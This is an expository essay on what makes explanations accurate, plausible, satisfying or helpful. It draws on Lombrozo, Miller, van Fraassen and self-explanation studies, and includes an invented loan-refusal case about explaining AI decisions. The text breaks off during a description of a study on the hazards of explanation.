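# Do explanations help people, and why can a faithful explanation fail to satisfy?

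## What an explanation is, and four ways it can be good

An explanation answers a question about why or how something is the case. A patient who asks why her knee hurts, or an engineer who asks why a bridge fell, wants more than the fact repeated. Philosophers have long argued about what an explanation must contain, and psychologists study when people ask for one and what they learn from it. Computer scientists took up the subject because machine-learning systems now read medical scans and score borrowers using calculations that nobody can follow by eye. The field of explainable AI tries to explain what those systems do.

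No single definition covers everything we call an explanation. Lombrozo (2012), in *Explanation and Abductive Inference*, suspects that the word refers to a cluster of phenomena that share a family resemblance but no common core. Still, it is hard to ask whether explanations help people without drawing a few distinctions.

### The activity and its product

The thing to be explained is the explanandum. If the patient asks why her knee hurts, the explanandum is the pain.

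Explaining is an activity in which someone looks for causes, tries out ideas and notices when they don't fit. An explanation is what this activity produces when it goes well, usually a sentence or a few. A person can spend an hour explaining and end up with no explanation, though Lombrozo cites evidence that failed attempts can still support later learning. A student who explains a worked problem to herself does the activity and may produce an explanation, while a student who reads the textbook's explanation gets only the product. A finding about one student therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

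Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which brought much of this research to computer scientists, adds that explanation is also a social process, in which an explainer passes knowledge to someone else. This process can fail even when the explanation itself is fine, because the listener already knew it, can't follow it, or wanted to know something else. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, go further and build their formal theory of causal explanation on the rules of conversation. On their account, features that people value in explanations follow from what it takes to communicate well about how things might have gone differently.

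Miller also distinguishes an explanation from a justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good, but need not describe how anybody reached it. A doctor who prescribes a drug out of habit can later defend the choice with a clinical trial she hadn't read at the time. The trial may justify the prescription well, but it doesn't explain why she made it.

### Why this rather than that

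The bank robber Willie Sutton, when asked why he robbed banks, is said to have answered, "Because that's where the money is." Lombrozo uses the joke to show that why-questions imply a contrast. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner almost certainly wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. In his example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", the foil might be leaving the door closed, opening the window, or Michael opening the door instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that equally well. A good answer cites something that explains why the fact happened rather than the foil.

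Contrast makes explaining easier as well as more exact. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", we need only say that the animal has six legs. Bees and flies have six legs too, so this does not show that the animal is a beetle, but the explanation only has to rule out a spider. Without a foil, the explainer would have to go through legs, wings, eyes and sting.

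Miller reports an objection from two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some why-questions ask about a plain fact rather than a contrast. People ask these out of curiosity, to see how something fits into the world, and a proper answer traces an unbroken chain of causes over time. On their view, people tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. That seems right, and it means most complaints about a decision are still contrastive, because the person expected a different result.

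Any explanation leaves out nearly all of the causes, with or without a foil. Suppose that Carl orders carrot cake rather than chocolate cake. Lombrozo observes that "carrot cake is his favourite" is enough of an explanation in most settings, although the full causal story runs back to the origin of the universe. She calls the full story the complete explanation and the small part that people offer the selected explanation. "Cake is delicious" belongs to the complete explanation but doesn't explain Carl's choice, because it is equally true of both cakes. Incompleteness is therefore not a fault by itself, and a selected explanation should be judged by whether it keeps the causes that bear on the question.

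### How it works and what it is for

Why is a tyre round? One answer describes the mould and the manufacturing process. This is a mechanistic explanation: it tells how parts and processes produce the effect. Another answer is that round tyres roll efficiently, which is a functional explanation, since it cites what the thing is for. (Lombrozo lists a third kind, the formal explanation, which cites only the category: it's round because it's a tyre. People accept that one for roundness but much less readily for blackness, though tyres are as reliably black as they are round.)

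The word "why" does not show which kind of explanation a person wants. According to Miller, the philosopher Daniel Dennett splits it into "how come?" and "what for?" Planets are spherical because of physics, and their shape has no purpose. Ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them to roll.

Functional explanations can seem backwards, because an effect appears to explain its own cause. Lombrozo replies that they are shorthand. Camouflage explains a tiger's stripes because the stripes of earlier tigers hid them, which helped produce the striped tigers of today. The shorthand is convenient but a little risky, because most people will readily give the camouflage answer while knowing almost nothing about how natural selection works.

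### Four standards

People call an explanation "good" for at least four different reasons.

The first is accuracy. An accurate explanation is true, and the causes it cites actually produced what it explains. When the explanation is of how an AI system reached its output, researchers call this faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a widely cited opinion paper, defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and argues that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so it will be wrong on some inputs. Testing whether an explanation is faithful is a separate, hard problem.

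Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) specifies that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its faulty reasoning.

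An explanation is satisfying if it leaves the person feeling that the question has been answered. Satisfaction is close to plausibility, and many studies don't distinguish them, but a reader may believe every word of an explanation and still feel that it missed the point of the question. Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation satisfying.

Helpfulness is a measurable improvement in what someone learns, predicts or decides. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls roughly this "utility" and lists tests of it, such as whether people accept an AI system's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. Asking people whether an explanation helped them measures something different. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who rated certain explanations helpful tended to conclude that the system's answer was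 correct, though it often wasn't.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text and presents them as the basis for its output. When the output is right, it highlights random meaningful words; when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so they will make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

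Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's claim. Jacovi and Goldberg's users benefit because the way the highlights look happens to correlate with whether the output is right. They would make mistakes if they treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the output, for instance by rewriting those words to change the result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, which would make one kind of helpfulness part of what faithfulness means.

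### A refused loan

An invented case shows how an explanation can meet one standard and fail another. A bank scores loan applications with a model that has 200 inputs. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600 points. Dana scores 571, so the bank refuses her. Compared with a typical applicant who just passed with 600, she loses 18 points for high credit card balances and 14 for two missed payments. The other 198 inputs, including her income, together put her 3 points ahead. She asks why she was refused, and here are four possible replies.

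| Reply to Dana | Accurate? | Plausible? | Satisfying? | Helpful to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complete list of 200 weights | Yes | Hard for her to judge | Probably not | No |
| "Your income is a little low for a loan of this size, so the repayments would stretch you" | No | Yes | Probably | No, it misleads her |
| "Your card balances are high and you missed two payments" | Nearly | Yes | Probably | Yes |
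| "You were scored as high risk" | True, but silent on what produced the score | Yes | Usually not | No |

The entries on satisfaction are guesses, and only asking many Danas would settle them. Some of the others need defending too.

The list of weights is as faithful as an explanation can get, because together with Dana's data it determines her score exactly. But it doesn't single out the factors that mattered most or show why she failed rather than passed. To find out what went wrong, she would have to multiply 200 pairs of numbers and compare the results with those of someone who passed. Some people would hesitate to call the list an explanation at all. Lombrozo's handbook entry *Explanation* describes experiments in which Waskan and colleagues told participants about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts. Participants were more willing to call the model an explanation if someone could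 understand it than if it was too complex for anyone ever to understand. In a follow-up, over 80% of participants falsely remembered reading that the model provided an explanation when the text described it as understood, compared with about 50% when the text described it as something nobody understood yet or ever would.

European law is similar. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that,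 under the judgment, a detailed step-by-step description is not enough on its own either. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, makes a fair objection that experts could condense the formula into something consumers can read, but only if they can get hold of it. So the "No" in the table's first row applies only to Dana. A consumer group with a statistician might find the 200 weights the most helpful of the four replies.

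The income story is dangerous because it is short, fits what most people believe about loans, and gives Dana something to do. She waits for a pay rise, applies again with the same card balances, and the bank refuses her again. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes designers of AI explanations as caught between "model-faithful rationales that no one can use", such as the 200 weights, and friendly stories only loosely tied to the model, such as the income story.

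The two-factor summary avoids this problem because it selects factors by contrast. It omits 198 inputs and slightly overstates the shortfall (32 points, when she was 29 short), but if she fixed both problems she would reach 603 and get the loan. Lenders in the United States already write letters of this kind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes a sample refusal that gives four reasons why the applicant scored poorly "compared with other applicants", including the CFPB's stock phrase "insufficient credit experience". The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, states that giving more than four reasons is "not likely to be helpful". It also requires lenders to name the factors that really counted, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

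Even so, the summary is good only for the question Dana asked. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats Dana's neighbourhood as a stand-in for her ethnicity could not find out from it.

"You were scored as high risk" nearly repeats the decision it is meant to explain. Under the US regulation, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. People may be less strict. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's research on "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but carry no information. People notice when an explanation is missing, but an empty one may satisfy them if nothing prompts them to look at it closely. Dana has a strong reason to look closely after being denied a loan.

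### Explanations of AI systems

Dana's model is unusually easy to explain because it only adds its inputs together. Most modern systems combine their inputs in much more complicated ways, and researchers have several methods for explaining these systems.

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the regions that contributed most. The minus 18 and minus 14 in Dana's case are feature attributions. For more complicated systems, widely used methods such as LIME and SHAP fit a simple, readable model to the system's behaviour around one input.

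A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the output, by the same system or another. Most feature attributions are post-hoc, and so is a paragraph that a second program writes to explain the first program's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training such a program on explanations written by people makes its explanations plausible but does not guarantee that they are faithful.

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces before its final answer. A model's own explanation is its reply when a user asks why it gave an answer.

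## What explanations are for

Dana wants a loan, so she asks why the bank refused her. But people also ask how the universe began, which they can do nothing about, and are pleased when someone tells them. Lombrozo's *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011) describes two answers philosophers have given to why we value explanations. The first is that explanations have intrinsic value, meaning they are worth having for their own sake or for the sake of understanding, which is itself worth having. The second is that they have instrumental value, meaning they help us get something else, such as better predictions.

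### Ends and means

The philosopher Michael Strevens grants that prediction and control are useful, but writes that "if science provides anything of intrinsic value, it is explanation". Carl Hempel, who did much to start the modern debate about explanation, similarly said in 1962 that two concerns drive science. People want to predict and control events, and apart from that, they are curious and want to understand the world.

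Hempel is better known for the second answer. In 1948 he and Paul Oppenheim wrote that explanation matters in science because it can help us predict. They held that we can anticipate new events, and to some extent control them, only as far as we can explain the facts we already have. Kenneth Craik, a philosopher and psychologist, had made much the same claim in 1943, when he called the power to explain "a kind of distance-receptor in time". A distance receptor is a sense organ, like the eye, that lets an animal detect things before it touches them.

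The social psychologist Fritz Heider gave a more everyday example in 1958. If he found sand on his desk, he would want to know why for a practical reason. If it came from a crack in the ceiling, he would know to expect more sand and could fix the crack.

Explanations can be both useful and valuable in themselves, as Lombrozo points out. A walk to work can likewise also be a pleasure. Psychologists can test whether explanations are useful, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would show understanding to be valuable in itself.

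### From explaining to predicting

Lombrozo argues for instrumental value roughly as follows:

1. Explaining affects which theories people come up with and how strongly they believe them.
2. People use those theories to predict and control what happens.
3. So explaining has instrumental value, though indirectly.

"Theory" here includes everyday beliefs, for example about how illnesses spread or why friends get angry.

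Lombrozo supports the first premise partly with learning experiments, in which people who explain what they are studying often find patterns that others miss. She also cites evidence that people come to think a claim more probable when they are asked to explain why it might be true, such as why risk-takers might make better firefighters.

The second premise is hard to deny, since someone who thinks germs cause illness will wash her hands more. The word "indirectly" matters in the conclusion because many explanations don't let you predict anything by themselves. If a mechanic explains why your car broke down last Tuesday, the explanation helps you later, through what you now believe about cars.

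The argument's weak point is that explaining might make people's theories worse. In the firefighter case, people became more confident without getting any new facts about firefighters. Lombrozo leaves open whether people are right to treat a good explanation as a sign of truth. In an earlier review, *The structure and function of explanations*, she warns that explanations built on false beliefs can perpetuate those beliefs. So the argument also has to assume that explaining improves people's theories more often than it damages them, which is probably true for some subjects and people and false for others.

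Lombrozo is careful to claim only that the evidence is consistent with explanation having instrumental value. Calling prediction the "function" of explaining would be a stronger claim. On many philosophical accounts, it would mean that people explain because doing so helped them or their ancestors to predict, through learning or natural selection. Some of our explanatory habits may instead be side effects. In her handbook chapter, she suggests that people might prefer simple explanations merely because they can't hold much in mind at once.

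Lombrozo argues that explanations feel like ends in themselves, even if they are tools, because nobody can observe how useful an explanation will be in future. People instead notice and respond to features that tend to go with usefulness, such as simplicity or a clear causal mechanism. The psychologist Alison Gopnik adds that the pleasure of explaining may reward us for building theories. *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, a review by Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), reports that people are more curious about the answer to a why-question when they expect to learn something useful from it. This fits the view that explanations are tools, although people's expectations of what will be useful are imperfect.

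### Explanation for Export

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, propose that an explanation should contain information that people can carry over, or "export", to new cases. They call this proposal Explanation for Export.

Their example is a forest fire. People explain it by the unattended campfire and don't mention oxygen, though the fire needed both. Every forest has oxygen, so knowing about it doesn't help anyone predict which forest will burn. Only some forests have an unattended campfire, and it makes a fire there more likely.

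For example, in a study that Lombrozo reviews, researchers told people that herring and tuna have a certain disease. People who knew little about fish thought that wolffish were more likely to have it than dolphins, because wolffish are more like tuna. Fishing experts could think of an explanation, for instance that tuna catch the disease by eating infected herring. Given that explanation, eating herring was the similarity that mattered, so the experts inferred that dolphins, which also eat herring, would get the disease too.

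Lombrozo and Carey arrived at their proposal through five experiments on functional explanations. In the first, 36 Harvard undergraduates read stories such as one about Sally, who owns a canyon park. Tourists picnic in the park's caves and prefer the large ones because they echo. Sally enlarges all her caves. Are her caves large "because larger caves produce audible echoes"?

When Sally had enlarged the caves to get echoes, 86% accepted this explanation. When she had enlarged them by accident, 17% did. In a third case, Sally enlarged the caves because she noticed that tourists liked large ones, but she didn't know that the echoes were the attraction. Only 50% accepted the explanation in this case, even though the echoes helped cause the enlargement.

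Misunderstanding doesn't seem to account for the other 50%. In a second experiment with similar stories, people correctly answered 81% of the time that the change would probably not have happened without the useful effect, but they accepted the functional explanation only 53% of the time. People also don't insist on a designer. When a lemur's large eyes had evolved by natural selection, 94% accepted that it had them because they are better for catching bugs.

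Lombrozo and Carey suspected that Sally's lucky guess looked like a one-off. In another experiment, some participants first read two similar stories, in which the same man copied whatever sold best without knowing why it sold. Their acceptance of the functional explanation in the third story was 81%, compared with 58% among people who read that story alone. Reading about repeated accidents produced no such increase. People apparently want a cause that belongs to a pattern, and they need patterns to predict new cases.

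These results are good evidence about which explanations people accept, at least people similar to the Harvard students who took part, but weaker evidence about why they accept them. Lombrozo and Carey devised their proposal to make sense of these results, and they did not measure whether people who accepted an explanation then made better predictions.

### The flagpole and the barometer

Explanations seem to matter for more than prediction, since we can sometimes predict an event without explaining it. Hempel and Oppenheim held that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the particular circumstances. Their account comes close to saying that anything that predicts an event explains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, this work and the reaction to it have shaped the discussion ever since. Two standard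 counterexamples show where the account fails.

Suppose a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon. The tangent of that angle is about 0.5, and dividing the pole's height by it gives a shadow about 20 metres long. This calculation explains the shadow's length. We can also run it backwards and multiply the shadow's length by 0.5 to get the pole's height. The law and the arithmetic are the same, and the prediction is just as reliable, but hardly anyone would say that the flagpole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 20 metres long.

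A sudden fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

So people can predict without explaining. Control, the other half of "prediction and control", better accounts for what explanations are for. Sawing the flagpole in half halves its shadow, but building a wall across the shadow only shortens the part on the ground and leaves the flagpole as it was. A barometer is enough for deciding whether to take an umbrella, but smashing it won't stop the storm. Lombrozo and Carey argue that explanations cite causes because people who want to change something need to know what causes it, not just what they can infer it from.

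### The question and the person asking it

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, tells a story in which a shadow seems to explain the height of the tower that casts it. The narrator is having tea on a terrace with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the tower's shadow moves towards them. "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" the narrator exclaims. The Chevalier replies that he built the tower in 1930 in memory of Marie Antoinette, who would then have been 175, and made it 175 feet high. The shadow's length follows from that height, the position of the sun and the laws of trigonometry.

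That night a maid gives the narrator another account. The Chevalier had murdered a maid he loved, and the tower marks the spot. He vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so in her version the shadow explains the tower's height.

Van Fraassen concludes that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words alone don't determine the question. A why-question has three parts: the topic, which is the fact the person asks about; the contrast-class, which is that fact together with what Miller calls its foils; and the relevance relation, which fixes the kind of reason the person wants. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates might want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. Both answers are true, but a person who wanted one will find the other irrelevant.

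He also proposes, less confidently, three tests for comparing answers: whether an answer is probably true, whether it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether a different answer makes it irrelevant. Suppose that a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, and rejects Janet, who applied to history. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women more often apply to departments that reject most applicants. Once we know Janet's department, knowing her sex doesn't change our estimate of her chances, so "because she applied to history" is a better answer than "because she is a woman".

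In the maid's story, the Chevalier's wish for a long shadow, rather than the shadow itself, seems to explain the tower, and he had that wish before he built it. The explanation then runs from cause to effect as usual, just as camouflage explains the tiger's stripes only because it helped the tiger's ancestors survive. This makes the story a less impressive exception.

A second worry is that the theory allows too many things to count as relevant. Van Fraassen accepts that witches' spells could be relevant to someone's question, and then relies on accepted science to reject an answer that cites them. Hardcastle's *A Problem-Solving Account of Scientific Explanation* develops a different pragmatic theory, partly to avoid objections that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised in 1987. On this theory, explaining means solving a problem that takes insight.

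The safest conclusion is that a person's interests determine which causes are worth mentioning, but not what causes what. Many philosophers don't include even this much in their theories. Harding and colleagues complain that those who recommend causal explanations for their usefulness then leave the asker's purposes almost entirely out of the theory.

### Whether the task changes the ratings

If van Fraassen and Lombrozo are right, people should rate the same explanation differently depending on what they are about to use it for. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tested this with 412 people online.

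Participants read about invented creatures and objects, such as the glenta, a microorganism that rises to the ocean's surface during the day. Light-seeking receptors make it rise, and at the surface it replenishes its oxygen. Participants rated an explanation of why it rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation was formal (it is a glenta, and glentas rise), mechanistic (its receptors make it rise) or functional (it rises to replenish its oxygen).

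Everyone read the same facts. What differed was the next task, in which participants had to guess whether a new creature or object had the same property. Some would learn whether it was of the same kind, others whether it had the same causes inside it, and others whether it had the same needs or purpose. These were the average ratings:

| Participants would guess from | Formal | Mechanistic | Functional |
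|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 |
| Causes | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 |
| Needs or purpose | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 |

People rated each type of explanation higher when it matched the task than they did on average in the other two tasks. The differences are only about half a point, but they are statistically significant. For mechanistic explanations, the difference comes from people who would guess from needs or purpose, who rated these explanations lower. People who would guess from causes rated them no higher than people who would guess from the kind did.

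Participants rated empty explanations, such as "Because some things can rise to the ocean's surface", poorly whatever the task, at about 2 on average. They recognised an empty reason when asked to rate it, though people may let one pass in conversation.

In a second experiment, 496 people played the role of a museum assistant. Each question spelled out the contrast, so that participants in different tasks would be answering the same question. The effect appeared again for mechanistic and functional explanations, but it was not significant for formal ones. The researchers found no sign that the task changed how probable people thought an explanation was. They excluded another 317 people who failed a memory check, so the result applies to fairly attentive readers.

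Vasilyeva and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 246 people, to check whether the task had merely drawn people's attention to causes or purposes. Some played a guessing game in which either causes or functions were the better clue. Mechanistic explanations averaged 7.97 among people who had learned that causes were the better clue, and 6.78 among those who had learned that functions were. In a different game, which drew attention to causes or functions without making them useful, the averages were 6.57 and 6.70. So usefulness seems to matter more than attention, at least for mechanistic explanations. The averages for functional explanations barely differed in either game.

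The task shifts people's ratings of explanations a little, but their preferences are fairly stable overall. In the first two experiments, people preferred mechanistic and functional explanations to formal ones in every task.

### Persuading and blaming

In all these experiments people wanted to understand or predict something, but outside the laboratory they often have other purposes. Lombrozo acknowledges that people also explain to persuade and to assign blame, and Vasilyeva and colleagues mention saving face. Explaining can also turn into justifying, as it did for the doctor who prescribed out of habit.

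The explainer and the listener may not want the same thing. In van Fraassen's story, the guest asks about the tower's shadow as a complaint, because he would like to stay on the terrace. The Chevalier answers with a piece of history that flatters his family and, if the maid is right, conceals a murder. The maid explains the tower to accuse him. She is presumably the victim, since she leaves by fading through the wall, so she is hardly neutral. Each explanation suits the person who gave it, and the guest has to work out for himself which to believe.

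Blame also affects which causes people mention. Suppose a campfire sets a forest alight after the park service has stopped clearing dead brush. A prosecutor will cite the campfire as the cause and the camper's lawyer will cite the brush, though both contributed. A ranger who wants to prevent the next fire may also cite the brush, because she can clear it but can't watch every camper. Explanation for Export describes the ranger's choice well. It fits the prosecutor's less well, since he needs to show what this camper did, whether or not that helps anyone predict fires elsewhere. Lombrozo accepts that explanations can have different functions.

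Dana and the bank have different purposes too. A loan officer who mainly wants to end the conversation needs an explanation that Dana will accept, and the story about her low income would be enough. Dana needs to know what to change, and she can't learn that from the story.

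## Learning and discovery through explaining

Lombrozo's argument requires that explaining improve people's beliefs. Psychologists have tested this by asking some people to explain what they are studying and giving others a different task. Explaining usually helps, but it improves some kinds of learning at the expense of others.

### Learning without new information

A snake whose venom paralyses muscles bites a man on the ankle, and he dies soon afterwards. How could a bite so far from any vital organ kill him? You probably already knew that blood carries substances around the body and that people use muscles to breathe. But you may never have combined these facts to conclude that a bite on the ankle can stop someone's breathing. If so, you have just learned something by explaining the death, and the only fact you had to be told was what the venom does.

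In *Learning By Thinking*, Lombrozo (2017) compares such cases to the thought experiments of Galileo and Einstein, who gained new insights without collecting new data. She suggests that people in these cases rearrange what they already know. This is possible because people don't automatically draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Someone can hold two beliefs for years before a question leads them to use both together.

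### Explaining a textbook to yourself

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, asked 24 American eighth-graders, aged about 13, a version of the snake question. It was one of dozens of questions in a test on the circulatory system.

Chi already had some evidence that explaining helps. In 1989 she and other colleagues had recorded eight college students talking as they studied worked examples in physics. The four who later solved the most problems (82% on average) had produced about 15 explanations per example, while the other four, who solved 46%, had produced about 3. But this could mean that good students explain more. To test whether explaining itself helps, the researchers had to get explanations from some pupils who might not otherwise have given them.

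In the 1994 experiment, 14 pupils read a 101-sentence textbook passage, one sentence per sheet, and explained aloud what each sentence meant. At 22 places the experimenter also asked them what some part of the system, such as a valve, was for. The other 10 pupils read the passage twice. Everyone took a test before and after.

The pupils who explained raised their scores by 32 percentage points, and those who read twice by 22. On the harder questions, which the passage didn't answer directly, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. The researchers also worked out how each pupil thought blood flows. Blood makes two loops, from the heart to the lungs and back, then from the heart to the rest of the body and back. Eight of the 14 explainers ended up with a correct and detailed picture, compared with only two of nine readers, excluding a tenth who had it from the start. Psychologists call this benefit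 of explaining the self-explanation effect, and have since found it in preschoolers and adults, and in subjects from arithmetic to reasoning about other people's beliefs.

Chi and colleagues had the second group read the passage twice to even out the study time, but the explainers still spent 2 hours and 5 minutes on average and the readers 1 hour and 6 minutes. Some of the explainers' advantage may come from the extra hour. The questions about what each part was for may also have helped by pointing pupils to what mattered. The sample was small, with 24 volunteers.

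Pupils who explained more also learned more. The four who explained most averaged 87 explanations and all reached the correct picture of blood flow, while only one of four who averaged 29 did. This comparison has the same weakness as the 1989 study, and Chi and colleagues accept that something else might have caused the difference. Academic ability doesn't seem to be the cause, since explainers with high and low scores on a standard school test improved by about the same amount.

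Surprisingly, many of the explanations were wrong. Chi and colleagues put the proportion at about a quarter, though their figures for the eight pupils just mentioned imply about 30% for the prolific explainers and half for the others. Yet the wrong explanations did no visible harm, since the results followed the same pattern when the researchers didn't count them.

### Why explaining might teach

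Explaining may help people learn by making them fill gaps. The passage stated the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts it mentioned. For example, it told pupils that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the body. One girl explained that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", though the sentences she had read didn't mention mixing. When asked, the explainers correctly gave 85% of the purposes that the passage stated and 73% of those it didn't. About 41% of their explanations connected a sentence to an earlier one, and another 30% connected it to everyday knowledge, such as the advice to eat a balanced diet. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a study of Chi's physics students, similarly reports that they explained by applying general principles from earlier in the chapter or by generalising from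 the example in front of them.

A better textbook could fill some of these gaps, but Chi and colleagues think one that spelled out every connection would be absurdly long.

Explaining can also expose mistakes. Before reading, one boy believed that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. Then he read that it returns from the lungs to the heart. "So it's pumped through another time," he said. Of the four students who gave fewer explanations, he was the only one who went on to reach the correct picture. Chi and colleagues suggest that stating a belief, even a false one, makes it easier to notice when a later sentence contradicts it.

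They contrast him with a student in someone else's research who had read about blood clots. The student gave the textbook answer about platelets and scabs when asked how a cut heals, but when asked for his own theory, he said the heart stops sending blood to the damaged vessel until it heals. He had learned the correct explanation without giving up the incorrect one. Chi and colleagues think that explaining one sentence at a time helps prevent this, because each contradiction is small enough to fix. That is plausible, but two students are not much evidence.

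A third possibility is that explaining makes people compare cases. Edwards, Williams and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task*. To explain why an animal is a beetle rather than a spider, for example, you have to look at both.

Finally, explaining may lead people to look for broad patterns. Lombrozo describes a study in which young children heard stories with a moral. Children often draw too specific a lesson from such stories, such as that dogs should be nice to three-legged dogs. Half of the children explained why certain events happened, while the others answered yes/no questions about the same events. Although nobody told the explainers whether they were right, they were much more likely to state the general moral, such as that you should be kind to people who are different.

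These possibilities could all occur together in a classroom. To isolate the last one, researchers needed material about which nobody had beliefs to repair.

### Glorps and drents

In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) invented eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Each robot had two colours, a square or round body, and a unique foot shape. The colours were unrelated to whether a robot was a glorp or a drent.

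Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so a rule based on body shape was easy to see and correctly classified 75% of the robots. A second rule worked for all eight, since every glorp's feet were pointy underneath and every drent's were flat. It was harder to find because the feet of two glorps had nothing in common except that they were pointy.

Williams and Lombrozo ran three experiments, each comparing explaining with a different task. In the first, people saw each robot for 50 seconds and typed either an explanation of why it might be a glorp (or drent) or a description of it. In the second, people spent 90 seconds on each of two robots, either explaining aloud or saying whatever they were thinking. For some people both robots fitted the body rule, and for others both were exceptions to it. In the third, people had two minutes with all eight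 robots and either typed explanations or studied however they liked. In all three experiments, people could see all eight robots while they studied, and afterwards they sorted new robots and reported what they thought the difference between glorps and drents was. The table shows how many people reported each rule.

| Experiment and task | People | Foot rule (fits all 8) | Body rule (fits 6) | Neither |
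|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Explain | 75 | 26 | 14 | 35 |
| 1: Describe | 75 | 6 | 40 | 29 |
| 2: Explain two typical robots | 60 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| 2: Explain two exceptions | 60 | 26 | 10 | 24 |
| 2: Think aloud about two typical robots | 60 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 2: Think aloud about two exceptions | 60 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| 3: Explain | 60 | 17 | 9 | 34 |
| 3: Study freely | 60 | 8 | 19 | 33 |

Explainers found the foot rule two to four times as often as the others. Both had the same study time, so extra time doesn't explain the difference. Explainers had also grasped the rule in a general form. In the first experiment, they were better than describers at sorting robots with foot shapes neither group had seen before.

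Even in the best condition, most explainers missed the foot rule. Explaining also didn't always make people more likely to find a rule. In the first experiment, explaining changed which rule people settled on, but 40 explainers found one or the other, compared with 46 describers.

Explainers may have done better because they more often described feet in general words like "pointy", while describers tended to name the particular shape, such as a triangle. Explainers didn't simply pay more attention to feet, since describers mentioned feet more often. Drawing people's attention to the exceptions wasn't enough, since only 8 of the 60 people who thought aloud about the exceptions found the foot rule. Explaining the exceptions may have been a little better than explaining typical robots, but the difference was reliable on only some measures.

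Another worry is that the instruction to explain hints that there is a rule. In the third experiment, Williams and Lombrozo asked people how likely it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. Explainers put the chance at 38% on average and the others at 42%, so the instruction doesn't seem to have worked as a hint.

Williams and Lombrozo base their own account on a view held by some philosophers. On this view, we explain a fact by showing that it belongs to a general pattern, and an explanation is better if its pattern covers more. Germs, for example, explain Bob's cold and a great many other illnesses. Someone who wants this kind of explanation will keep looking if a rule leaves out two robots. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* measured separately whether people thought of the right hypothesis and how they judged it against the evidence,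 and found that explaining helped them think of it.

### What explaining costs

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hinder learning when the pattern is unreliable. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, tested this with 240 people, who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could get a perfect score by memorising the colours. Each also had a feature, such as heavy insulation, that suited it to a cold or a hot climate. For half of the people, every Dax suited the cold and every Kez suited the heat. For the others, two of the ten vehicles broke this pattern.

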